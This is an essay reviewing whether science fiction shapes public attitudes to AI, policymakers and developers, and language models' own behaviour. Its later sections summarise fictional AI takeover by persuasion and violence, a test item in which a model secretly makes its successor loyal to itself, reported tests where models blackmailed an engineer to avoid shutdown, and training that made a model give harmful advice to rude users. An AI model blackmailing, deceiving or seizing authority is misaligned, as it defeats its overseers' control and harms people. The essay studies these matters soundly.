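Americans tend to be more anxious about AI than people in the other countries they have been compared with. Faverio and Kikuchi report that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew has surveyed. The idea of AI as a perfect friend worried many Britons, but Cave and colleagues warn against applying their British results to the rest of the world, and mention that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. Japanese children have been watching Doraemon, a robot devoted to one hapless boy, since the 1970s.

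## Does science fiction change what people believe about AI?

The public's fears about AI look much like the plots of science fiction, and there are several possible reasons. Films may have taught people what to fear, writers may have borrowed fears people already had, or real computers may have worried both writers and the public. Researchers who think stories partly shape these fears have two main explanations of how.

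### Cultivation and transportation

*Cultivation* is the theory that watching a kind of programme for a long time changes how viewers see the real world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross applied it to television in 1976. A man who watches police dramas every evening sees more murders in a month than most people encounter in a lifetime, and he may come to think his own street is dangerous. The theory predicts that this effect builds slowly with the hours watched, so one film should make hardly any difference.

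Later researchers applied cultivation theory to separate genres, so the mix of plots within a genre matters. In Noessel's count, machines that try to subjugate people came up more often than machines that people rely on too much. If the theory is right, a devoted viewer of science fiction should expect AI that attacks people, like Skynet, more than AI that makes people dependent, like the humanoids.

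*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story. In experiments published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's and thought better of its main character. The usual explanation is that following the story leaves absorbed readers little attention for arguing with it. On this account, a single story can change someone's beliefs, but the effect depends on how absorbed they are, so a viewer who answers emails throughout *Her* should finish the film with the same opinions.

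Hours of viewing may change beliefs about AI because viewers become absorbed in the stories, and people who enjoy being absorbed by science fiction will look for more of it.

Neither theory implies that audiences will end up frightened. A reader absorbed in "Friendship Is Optimal" might come away dreading CelestAI, or wishing for a PonyPad. Science fiction may also influence its audience's beliefs less than other stories do. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes an experiment in which readers used information from a story to answer questions about the real world. They relied on it less when the story was fantastic than when it had an ordinary setting, possibly because readers can more easily separate a strange world from their own.

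### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

In 2015, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee asked a representative sample of 1,541 Americans how much science fiction they watched and how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. About 26 per cent reported moderate or high fear, and people who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the research, takes this as confirmation that viewing can predict fear.

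How much science fiction people watch predicts very little of how much they fear AI. The correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If we split the respondents into equal halves by how much they watched, and again by how afraid they were, a correlation of that size would put 53 of every 100 heavy viewers in the more fearful half, compared with 47 of every 100 light viewers.

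Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh give that figure of 0.06 in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (2024), but still conclude that dark portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. Their review makes the fullest case that frightening stories make people more afraid of AI, but the case is shaky. They count nine studies in some places and eight in others. Several of these studies could not have measured an effect on audiences. One analysed press coverage of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and another is Cave and Dihal's sorting of hopes and fears. Bo and colleagues also credit the figure of 26 per cent to a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics, whereas Pintér attributes it to Liang and Lee.

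A more recent American survey, published in 2025, suggests the opposite. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 adults about two technologies that exist only in fiction: uploading human minds to a computer and terraforming, or making another planet habitable. Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching, and how closely they followed news about science and technology. The table shows how much their ratings of support (0 to 4) and likelihood (0 to 3) changed with each step up on those scales.

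| For each step up in | Support for uploading | Thinking uploading likely | Support for terraforming | Thinking terraforming likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching science fiction | 0.31 | No clear link | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Immersion while watching | No clear link | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Following science news | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Support for mind uploading, the technology that empties the Earth in "Friendship Is Optimal", was highest among the most frequent viewers of science fiction. People who watched science fiction nearly every day rated their support almost a point higher than those who hardly watched it, enough to move a typical respondent from mild opposition to mild support.

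Regular viewers of science fiction have almost certainly seen unpleasant versions of mind uploading. In the series *Black Mirror*, "San Junipero" reunites two dead lovers in a simulated town, but "White Christmas" has uploaded minds kept as household servants, and "Black Museum" has one that visitors repeatedly electrocute. If dark stories simply frightened people, regular viewers should have been more hostile to the idea. One explanation is that even a menacing film shows what a technology would be like to use, which makes it more appealing. The horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) apparently raised enthusiasm for virtual reality this way.

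Neither theory fits the results perfectly. Total hours of television and film had no significant correlation with any of the four answers, which counts against cultivation in its original form, though the genre version does better. Immersion correlated with three of the answers but not with support for uploading, where the responses of CelestAI's readers suggest transportation should have had an effect. The survey also asked about science fiction in general, so it can't distinguish supporters of uploading who watched stories about it, such as "San Junipero", from those who watched space battles.

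Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, come closer to the persuasive machine because they asked about love as well as destruction. They showed focus groups at the University of Texas clips from *Terminator 2*, *Her* and other works, and then surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. Respondents who found AI on screen realistic were more likely to see real AI as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than to imagine it taking jobs or watching people. Belief in Samantha and belief in Skynet seem to go together, at least among people who trust films. Most respondents, however, did not think they could form an emotional bond with an AI themselves. (Theodore might have said the same before he installed one.)

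The survey also linked entertainment to more ordinary worries. Bo and colleagues report that people who got information about AI from entertainment were 1.39 times as likely as others to believe that it could take their jobs. The figure is probably an odds ratio, which would mean that if 50 in 100 other people believed this, about 58 in 100 of the entertainment group did.

### Did the films make the fans?

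All of these surveys found correlations, which don't show what caused what. People who already believe that machines could love us will find *Her* realistic. People who are terrified of robots may watch every film about them or avoid the films altogether. If they avoid the films, a survey could miss a real effect on everyone else.

People choose what they watch, and whatever leads them to choose it may also shape their opinions. This problem is called *self-selection*. In an invented town of 1,000 people, science fiction films have no effect on anybody. Most of the town's 400 gadget lovers watch science fiction, and most other people don't. Sixty per cent of the gadget lovers support mind uploading, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else.

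| | Watch science fiction | Don't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Gadget lovers | 320, of whom 192 support uploading | 80, of whom 48 do |
| Everyone else | 120, of whom 24 support uploading | 480, of whom 96 do |
| Whole town | 440, of whom 216 (49%) support uploading | 560, of whom 144 (26%) do |

A researcher would find no difference in support between viewers and non-viewers who were equally keen on gadgets. Without asking about gadgets, she would find nearly twice as much support among viewers and might credit the films. The survey of 1,015 adults controlled for age, income, religion and several other factors, including how closely people followed science news. That should account for some of the enthusiasm for technology that leads people to science fiction, though probably not all of it.

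Asking the same people twice is a partial remedy, because it shows whether viewers' opinions change. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a national panel of Americans to study changes in support for AI during 2020. When respondents described AI in their own words, 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, such as the Terminator or HAL.

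Watching science fiction predicted a person's support for AI only in combination with other habits. According to Pintér's summary of the results, science fiction viewers who followed technology news were more supportive of AI, while those who often talked about technology with other people were less supportive. Brewer and colleagues had expected the first result because news coverage at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger. They reasoned that this coverage would strengthen the appeal of friendly machines on screen and weaken the impact of menacing ones.

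If they are right, the same film can push two people in opposite directions, and an average across all viewers will show almost no effect. But the panel couldn't show how these people's views would have changed without the films. A technology enthusiast may have been growing keener on AI in 2020 regardless of what he watched.

### What happens when researchers choose the film?

An experiment avoids self-selection by deciding at random who sees the film. Gadget lovers end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the film.

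Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's study of "killer robots", weapons that can attack without a human operator, is only partly an experiment. The polling firm YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for them in 2013, and they published the results in 2018. Pintér lists four effects they looked for. They varied how the issue was framed and whether respondents were first reminded of science fiction, but neither made a significant difference. The other two effects depended on what respondents had already watched. Those who consumed more science fiction were much more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of it, and viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* opposed them more than viewers of *Star Trek*.

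The strongest result is therefore open to the same objection as the surveys, because those viewers chose to watch *Star Trek*. A person who dislikes war might already prefer it to *The Terminator*. The effect of a reminder on heavy viewers is more interesting, because it suggests that films may leave impressions that affect viewers' opinions only when recalled.

A later experiment by members of Brewer's team used pictures rather than films. Participants read a text that described AI as either a force for progress or a danger out of control, alongside images of either helpful robots or villains such as Skynet. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text and the helpful robots, and lowest among those who got the alarming text and the villains. Like the panel study, this suggests that fiction influences opinion in combination with other messages. However, people can't become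 absorbed in a film still for long, as they can in a story.

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two whole films. *Robot & Frank* (2012) is about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory who befriends his service robot, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012) is a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. Neither film was well known, and the two groups reported being almost equally absorbed. The students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly after the film and again about two weeks later.

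Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots were for, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were not clearly more willing to use one. Their willingness was an estimated 0.16 points higher, and with so few students the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a third of a point lower to two thirds of a point higher.

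Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their own principles, and students who felt that were more willing to use them. The film does seem to have given students a clearer idea of the robots. But the other links are correlations among the students, so self-selection could again play a part. A student who already liked robots, for example, may have found it easier to say what they could do. The researchers also acknowledge that a clearer idea of a technology might put some people off it.

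*Robot & Frank* is the closest these experiments come to a persuasion story. Frank doesn't want the robot until he discovers that it will help him burgle houses. The robot is friendly and the film is fairly gentle, and Appel and colleagues note that a story about dangerous human arrogance might have produced more negative answers. Absorption in the story made no difference to the results. This is weak evidence against transportation, but the study was too small to settle the matter.

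Pintér finds few other experiments and no long-term studies. In one experiment he describes, 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Nearly half then thought a technological takeover was realistic, but the students' earlier views are unknown.

### Does it matter that the machine sounds human?

Audiences who hear Samantha laugh in *Her* or HAL plead for its life in *2001: A Space Odyssey* may pick up the habit of describing machines as if they were people, and this habit may make AI seem more capable or more dangerous. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used factual texts to test whether such language has this effect. They studied 815 Americans, most of whom read articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Each set of articles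 had two versions. In the set about language models, one version referred to how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers compared answers before and after reading on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. With both technologies combined, the evidence on 12 measures favoured little or no effect from the humanlike wording, and the evidence on the other was inconclusive. Any immediate effect on opinion was modest at most. The researchers leave open the possibility that years of such language could have a larger effect, as cultivation theory would predict.

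A further 97 people read unaltered extracts from articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, about 37 to 1 for safety testing and far higher for the effect on society. The result was inconclusive for losing control of AI, the fear closest to the stories, even after several pages of warnings.

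A text can shift opinion in a single sitting, but its content seems to matter more than whether it describes software as thinking. This gives some support to novelists accused of misleading the public by giving a computer a personality. But Hou and colleagues didn't test fiction, which can do more than describe software as thinking. Viewers of *Her*, for example, spend two hours hearing Samantha laugh and get jealous.

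### What people can imagine and what they expect

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) examined whether films affect which futures people can picture, as well as which ones they think likely. (Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review.) They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for between half an hour and an hour each. They held thirty interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded students of science, engineering and mathematics. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

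The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however improbable. They asked separately what the student expected to happen. The separation matters because a person can describe a robot war in detail and be quite sure it will never happen. If a survey asks only how worried she is, her answer may reflect how vividly she imagines the war as well as how great she thinks the danger is.

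Students easily imagined bad futures. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others named *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third of the sample used film titles as shorthand, trusting the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student said simply "Like the Matrix!" when asked for a distant negative future.

British researchers Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger had come across the same habit years earlier, when they studied 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. According to Pintér, participants often mentioned science fiction, but many did so ironically or as a joke, to illustrate an opinion more than to support it. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for the public's worries lets them avoid discussing whether the worries are reasonable.

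The Budapest students had more trouble describing good futures. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but their descriptions tended to be brief and vague. Only a few mentioned a hopeful example from science fiction, citing *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some of those who said the opposite may have been expressing a wish, like the man who found the good future easier because he wanted it to happen.

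Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the *imagination gap*. People can borrow a plot, characters and a turning point from existing dystopias, but they have to invent nearly everything when they describe a good society. The students' good futures therefore stayed close to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Their bad futures were usually a century or two away and involved the collapse of civilisation.

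### Did they picture comfortable dependence?

In Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with students, one woman described a world in which machines do everything and people are no longer useful, "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E". The negative futures students raised included alienation and people "becoming not needed", as well as uprising and machine dictatorship. Vicsek and Pinter don't say how many students raised each theme, so we can't tell which was more common, although the first film that came to mind for many was about killing machines.

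Another woman mentioned films in which a person's emotional bond with an AI leads to trouble, and said she couldn't imagine feeling such a bond herself.

Ease was by far the most common theme in the good futures. One man looked forward to an "almost idyllic coexistence between humans and robots", with the robots there to serve and help. The humanoids promised Aurora Underhill much the same in their glossy booklet. These students' best outcome was the third step of the persuasion plot, in which people gladly accept a service. Most of them didn't go on to the fourth step, where nobody can cancel it. They also regarded moderate versions of this future as the most achievable, so they expected something closer to the opening of "With Folded Hands" than to anything in *The Terminator*.

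This suggests that people have fewer familiar images of danger from stories about persuasion than from stories about war, though it doesn't mean the students were wrong to want a dishwasher. A student who wanted to explain how a helpful machine could become a problem could cite *WALL-E*, but few other stories that an interviewer could be relied on to know.

### Influence without watching

Of the 60 students, 6 thought science fiction was entirely unrealistic and 2 thought it was highly realistic. The rest typically thought it contains some truth that film-makers exaggerate for drama. Many thought the alarming parts were 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

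Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of them brought it up unprompted during the interview. Across the whole sample, 50 people brought it up unprompted. Many of them didn't care for the genre and had picked up its plots from jokes, conversation and the internet. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

That remark raises a problem for every survey that compares heavy viewers with light ones. If people who never watch science fiction still know what Skynet did, the comparison group has been exposed too. Measuring viewing hours then can't show whether a correlation of 0.06 means that films have little influence or that they have influenced nearly everybody to a similar degree.

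The second group of students relied less on films. By then many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Some thought using AI showed how exaggerated the films were, while others wondered what would come next if a program could already converse so well. In 2021 and 2022 students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. By 2024 that assumption had largely disappeared. The two groups were different people, so the interviews can't show that anyone changed their mind, but ChatGPT is an obvious explanation for the difference.

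It is less clear whether science fiction caused the imagination gap. Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever films people have seen. One student suggested this when he said that a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama. To test the two explanations, researchers would need to study people who grew up on cheerful stories about machines, perhaps in Japan, where Doraemon is a household name. They can't settle the question with sixty students in one European capital, most of whose references were to American films.

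If the gap is real, though, it matters even when nobody believes the films. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't picture a good future in any detail will struggle to argue for one and will leave the choice to whoever builds the machines. They also point out that a real danger may be easier to dismiss because it sounds like a film.

### Persuasion or violence?

None of these studies separates the effect of stories about persuasion from the effect of stories about violence. Young and Carpenter compared frightening series with hopeful ones, and the survey about mind uploading grouped all science fiction together. Nader and colleagues asked about machines as lovers and as destroyers, but they didn't assign some people to watch *Her* and others *The Terminator*. Even that experiment would not have separated the two effects, because the films differ in many other ways, including how they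 end.

A proper test would change only how the machine in the story gets its way. For example, a writer could make four versions of a short film about a care robot in a small town, all equally long and gripping.

| Version | What the robot does | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Helps so well that people hand over one decision after another | The town can no longer overrule it |
| Violence | Takes control by locking doors and killing those who resist | The town can no longer overrule it |
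| Service | Helps, and stops when people ask it to | The town remains in charge |
| No robot | A human nurse does the same work | The town remains in charge |

The first two versions end with the same loss of control, so any difference between their audiences must come from how it is lost. Comparing the first with the third would show whether viewers respond to the loss or merely to a helpful robot. The researchers would need about 400 people for each version, or 1,600 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation) between two versions.

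The researchers would question everyone before the film, straight after it and again some months later. They would ask separately what viewers could imagine and what they expected, as Vicsek and Pinter did, and include the two questions that test for the third-person effect. Finally, they would observe what people did. Each viewer might plan a week's meals with an assistant program that gives mostly good advice, while the researchers counted how often the viewer checked a suggestion before accepting it.

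If violence is what frightens audiences, the second film should raise fear of AI and the first should have little effect. If persuasion stories work as warnings, people who saw the first film should check the assistant's advice more often than people who saw the third. But they might check it less, because a film that makes a robot attractive enough to win over a whole town could also win over part of its audience. The survey on mind uploading found the most support among those who had watched the most science fiction.

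## Have the stories influenced the people who govern and build AI?

A story that leaves most of its audience unmoved can still matter if it influences one person who signs laws or designs products. It may also affect AI systems themselves, because they learn from text that includes novels, film plots and arguments about both.

The best-documented case of a film changing policy on computers is forty years old. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and a few days later he asked his most senior general whether that could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the general reported back that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The AI cases have some of these steps, but none has the full sequence of a film, a question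 it prompted, an answer and a decision.

### Biden's film and Vance's reading

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, in which an AI fakes people's voices, one weekend at Camp David. If Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, Reed said, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed was speaking as Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order required companies building the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government and called for ways to label AI-generated content.

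Reed's remark suggests that Biden was worried already, and the dates fit. The film opened on 12 July 2023. By 21 July the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and announced that it was developing an executive order. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Those could have produced the labelling rules without any help from Tom Cruise. The anecdote is good evidence that Biden saw the film, but weak evidence that it changed anything in the order. (An aide with an order to publicise also had a reason to tell it.)

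"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a detailed story about the next few years of AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview in Rome that he worried about this sort of thing and had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". He didn't give a title, but he almost certainly meant "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo had just discussed on Douthat's programme.

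Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In "AI 2027", fear of losing to China stops American leaders from slowing down, so Vance had read the warning and still found the reason for racing persuasive. The administration's AI plan, published that July, had "Winning the Race" in its title. The interview shows that scenario writers can reach the vice president, but not that they changed his mind.

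Vance also worried that teenagers who get used to chatbots will find people less satisfying, because people have needs of their own. This is close to the fear of alienation that half of Britons expressed in 2019. He didn't link this worry to any story, and as a father of three he probably didn't need a story to have it.

### Altman and *Her*

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could laugh and hold a spoken conversation. Some viewers thought it flirted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" on social media and wrote on his blog that the new voice felt like AI from the movies. The previous September he had called Spike Jonze's film *Her* prophetic about how people would use AI.

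A week after the demonstration, Scarlett Johansson, who voices Samantha in the film, said that she had refused Altman's request to voice ChatGPT. She said he had told her that her voice would comfort people, and that he contacted her agent again two days before the launch. She was then shocked to hear a voice that sounded like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said that it belonged to another actress, cast before it approached Johansson. Documents that the *Washington Post* examined supported this.

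Altman's own words and his approaches to Johansson are the strongest evidence that one of these stories influenced a developer. They show that he admired *Her* and wanted people to think of it when they used his product, but not that OpenAI built a talking assistant because of it, since Apple had put one in its phones two years before the film came out.

If *Her* did influence the product, it did so by making an AI companion appealing. Samantha leaves Theodore, but Altman seems to have been more interested in how pleasant she was to have around. Stories about machines charming enough to be dangerous may also give engineers ideas for products.

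### Do researchers reason from fan fiction?

People who study the risks of AI face the opposite accusation, that stories have frightened them. On a forum where many of them write, one commenter argued that much of the writing about AI doom resembles good fan fiction. He suspected that many newcomers had arrived through "Friendship Is Optimal" or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity. He concluded that their fears came from stories and deserved little weight.

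Another user replied that this was clearly false. The commenter then accepted that his critic's colleagues didn't base their research on fan fiction, but still worried that non-experts on the forum did so without noticing. A third user, who expected AI to end badly, had for this reason decided not to read the Harry Potter novel.

Nobody in the exchange counted anything, so it shows little more than that some people suspect an influence. Even a count of who had read which story would not show whether the story convinced them of the argument. The dates also weaken the accusation, because Bostrom's paperclip machine came nine years before Iceman's pony story, and so researchers were already discussing the danger. The pony story could have drawn people to the argument without being the source of it.

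The stories could also have affected which dangers seem natural to the people who govern and build AI. A newcomer who starts with CelestAI may readily believe in one machine with one fixed goal and not think to ask whether real systems have stable goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives reasons to doubt that they do. This influence is harder to detect than a bad argument because it involves assumptions people don't think to question.

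### Stories written as warnings

Some people concerned about AI write their own stories, called *scenario fiction*, to show how they think a disaster could happen. The stories differ in how much the disaster depends on persuasion.

In "A Friendly Face" (2023), written by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, an AI defeats humanity mostly by persuasion. A company releases a personal assistant, Friendlyface, whose training rewards it for decisions that are lawful, healthy for the user and ones the user is glad of in hindsight. It asks permission before it acts and encourages people to see their friends. Testers say nobody has ever understood them so well, and one says it saved her marriage.

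The company's managers use it too. At a mountain retreat where all devices are banned, the finance chief admits that Friendlyface writes her emails. Each morning she reads them and says "send", sometimes without knowing who the recipient is, and it always works out. She asks the chief executive whether he would fire her or the machine if he had to choose. He laughs uneasily and says he would fire her. A year after the launch, the board members are figureheads who take suggestions that sound like orders. She has left to look for a job where she can decide something, but she doesn't find one.

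Friendlyface later uses force against the few who still resist. The writers never reveal its goal, and one reader complained that he couldn't tell whether the ending was bad. The writers replied that they had left out the details but expected everyone to die.

Persuasion plays a smaller part in *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Growiec, 2025), by the economist Jakub Growiec. An AI called OnionAI already controls the world's weapons when it introduces itself to the public. It ends wars, exposes organised criminals and finds treatments for cancer. It also offers people easy, well-paid jobs and relief from most of their decisions, and renames itself AIAIAI so that people will find it funny. A woman in Rio de Janeiro is glad that she can walk home safely at night.

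In 2034 the machine painlessly kills 85 per cent of humanity because it has concluded that the survivors will be better off, and it offers each survivor a personalised justification. Two years later a woman called Kate wonders aloud whether this was for the best, given what people had been doing to the climate. Her husband reminds her that only two of their daughter's twenty classmates survived. By then tiny robots in everyone's brain are suppressing distress, so her opinion is no better evidence than Forester's was about the humanoids. A few months later the machine kills the remaining people.

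In *Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025), the narrator, an AI assistant that fears its maker will replace it, tries to win people over but at first fails. It gives politicians advice that suits its plans and spreads stories that set people against each other. A third of humanity understands what it is doing and opposes it. Another third doesn't believe a machine could be acting alone and blames the first third. The rest support the machine, wait to see what happens, or can't take it in. Facing defeat, the machine releases a plague. Persuasion works on the survivors, who lose themselves in digital worlds that please them more than "sex, money, power, and social media combined".

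Persuasion matters more in one of the two endings of "AI 2027". Officials rely on an AI called Agent-5 because its advice is excellent, and those who talk to it all day would miss it as they would a best friend. It argues for its own promotion better than anyone can argue against it, and the government gives it more and more authority before it kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the developers slow down and people stay in charge. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had written "The Whispering Earring" thirteen years earlier.

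Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a similar story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, needs people to do physical work for it, so it pays some and befriends others online, and many of them don't know they are working for a machine. It later makes itself useful in a medical emergency that it secretly caused. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this plot. They compare the situation to a game against a far stronger chess player, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves will beat you.

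### Is a made-up disaster evidence of anything?

Yudkowsky himself made the best-known objection to this kind of story in a 2007 essay, where he complained that discussions of AI kept starting from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He called this generalizing from fictional evidence. A film-maker hasn't observed the future and chooses events because they are exciting, so a film isn't even a biased sample of what might happen. A film also draws attention to one possibility out of a huge number, and people then argue about that one, even if only to deny that real AI will be like the Terminator.

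Detail makes the problem worse, because it makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Suppose a plot needs eight things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance if the ones before it have happened. Readers may find every step plausible, but the chance of all eight is 0.8 to the power of 8, or about 17 per cent. A low figure for one plot isn't entirely reassuring, though, because other plots may lead to the same disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with chess, and it means the case for danger has to rest on arguments that don't depend on Sable.

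The case for writing scenarios anyway is that a plot forces its writers to be specific. The claim that AI could persuade its way to power is hard to dispute because it is vague. "A Friendly Face" shows who trusts the machine, when and why. One reader thought a takeover by persuasion was likelier than most people believed, but objected that the story left out hacking and the acceleration of research. Kokotajlo also commented, two years before "AI 2027", and the team extended a scene in response.

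Growiec makes a stronger claim in his afterword, that we can prevent bad outcomes only by anticipating them. He openly takes a side, inviting readers to join protests against building advanced AI. His first story does a very good job of exposing the assumption that an AI's good behaviour is evidence of its safety. Eighteen months after the machine takes power, a blogger has lowered an estimate of the chance of human extinction from above 90 per cent to about 30 per cent because the machine has behaved so nicely.

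That lowers the odds of disaster from 9:1 to 3:7. The change is justified only if the good behaviour is 21 times as likely from a friendly machine as from a dangerous one. But a dangerous machine that still needed people's cooperation would behave nicely too, as the one in *Universal Paperclips* did, so the blogger's estimate should hardly have changed. We can check this reasoning without believing the plot, and this seems to be the right way to use scenario fiction. It can show that a reassuring argument overlooks a possibility, but not how often real machines will behave that way.

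### Can a language model learn to play the villain?

Language models learn in stages. In *pretraining*, a model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and learns to predict what comes next. In *post-training*, its developers teach it to act as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text contains plenty of stories in which an AI turns on people. A model that has learned from them to predict that an AI will misbehave might do so itself once somebody tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. (A *misaligned* system acts against what the people responsible for it intend.)

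Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), varying only what the text said about AI. One version got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including science fiction villains such as HAL, which removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two got ordinary text plus roughly 1 per cent specially generated documents, which showed AI behaving badly in one case and well in the other when the stakes were high. These documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also news articles, lectures and research papers.

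The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, based on a passage in "AI 2027", the model was designing its own successor and could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The generated documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The researchers left the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

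| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Reading about AI evidently affects a model's choices, but the evidence that examples of villainous AI make models behave badly is weaker than it looks. Choosing at random would produce 50 per cent misaligned choices, so even the model given extra examples of villainous AI showed no clear preference for misaligned choices. The effect also disappeared in situations that the documents hadn't covered. Good examples had a far larger effect, which extended to those situations.

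Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had seen good examples. The model that had seen extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away once a model can recognise it. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training.

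These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, very different from the systems people use. The filter also removed nearly everything about AI, from film villains to technical papers on how AI might deceive people, so the drop from 45 to 31 per cent doesn't show how much fiction was to blame. Researchers' warnings about misaligned AI may have contributed as much as films did.

### Anthropic's better stories

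Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blames science fiction for some of its models' worst behaviour in tests. In 2025 it put models from several developers in fictional workplace scenarios where an AI faced being shut down, and some blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it in that test.

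*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, suggests that Claude treated the set-up as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. The paper says Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character.

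They tried to correct these expectations by generating more fiction and training the model on it. The new stories were about an AI that acts on the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, and they did not mention blackmail. Training on them improved the model's behaviour in the tests, and combining them with documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Bad stories didn't necessarily cause the blackmail, because good examples could help a model whatever had gone wrong. Anthropic also got excellent results without any stories, by training the model on thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. A small set of these conversations worked as well as a set 28 times larger that imitated the tests. The experiments support the idea that stories can improve a model. It is plausible that science fiction caused the blackmail, but the experiments don't prove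 it.

### Which characters does a model copy?

If models do pick up habits from stories, the type of villain may matter. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this with human characters. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about someone giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after the other person is insulting. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with users who turned rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the figure for rude users was under 1 per cent.

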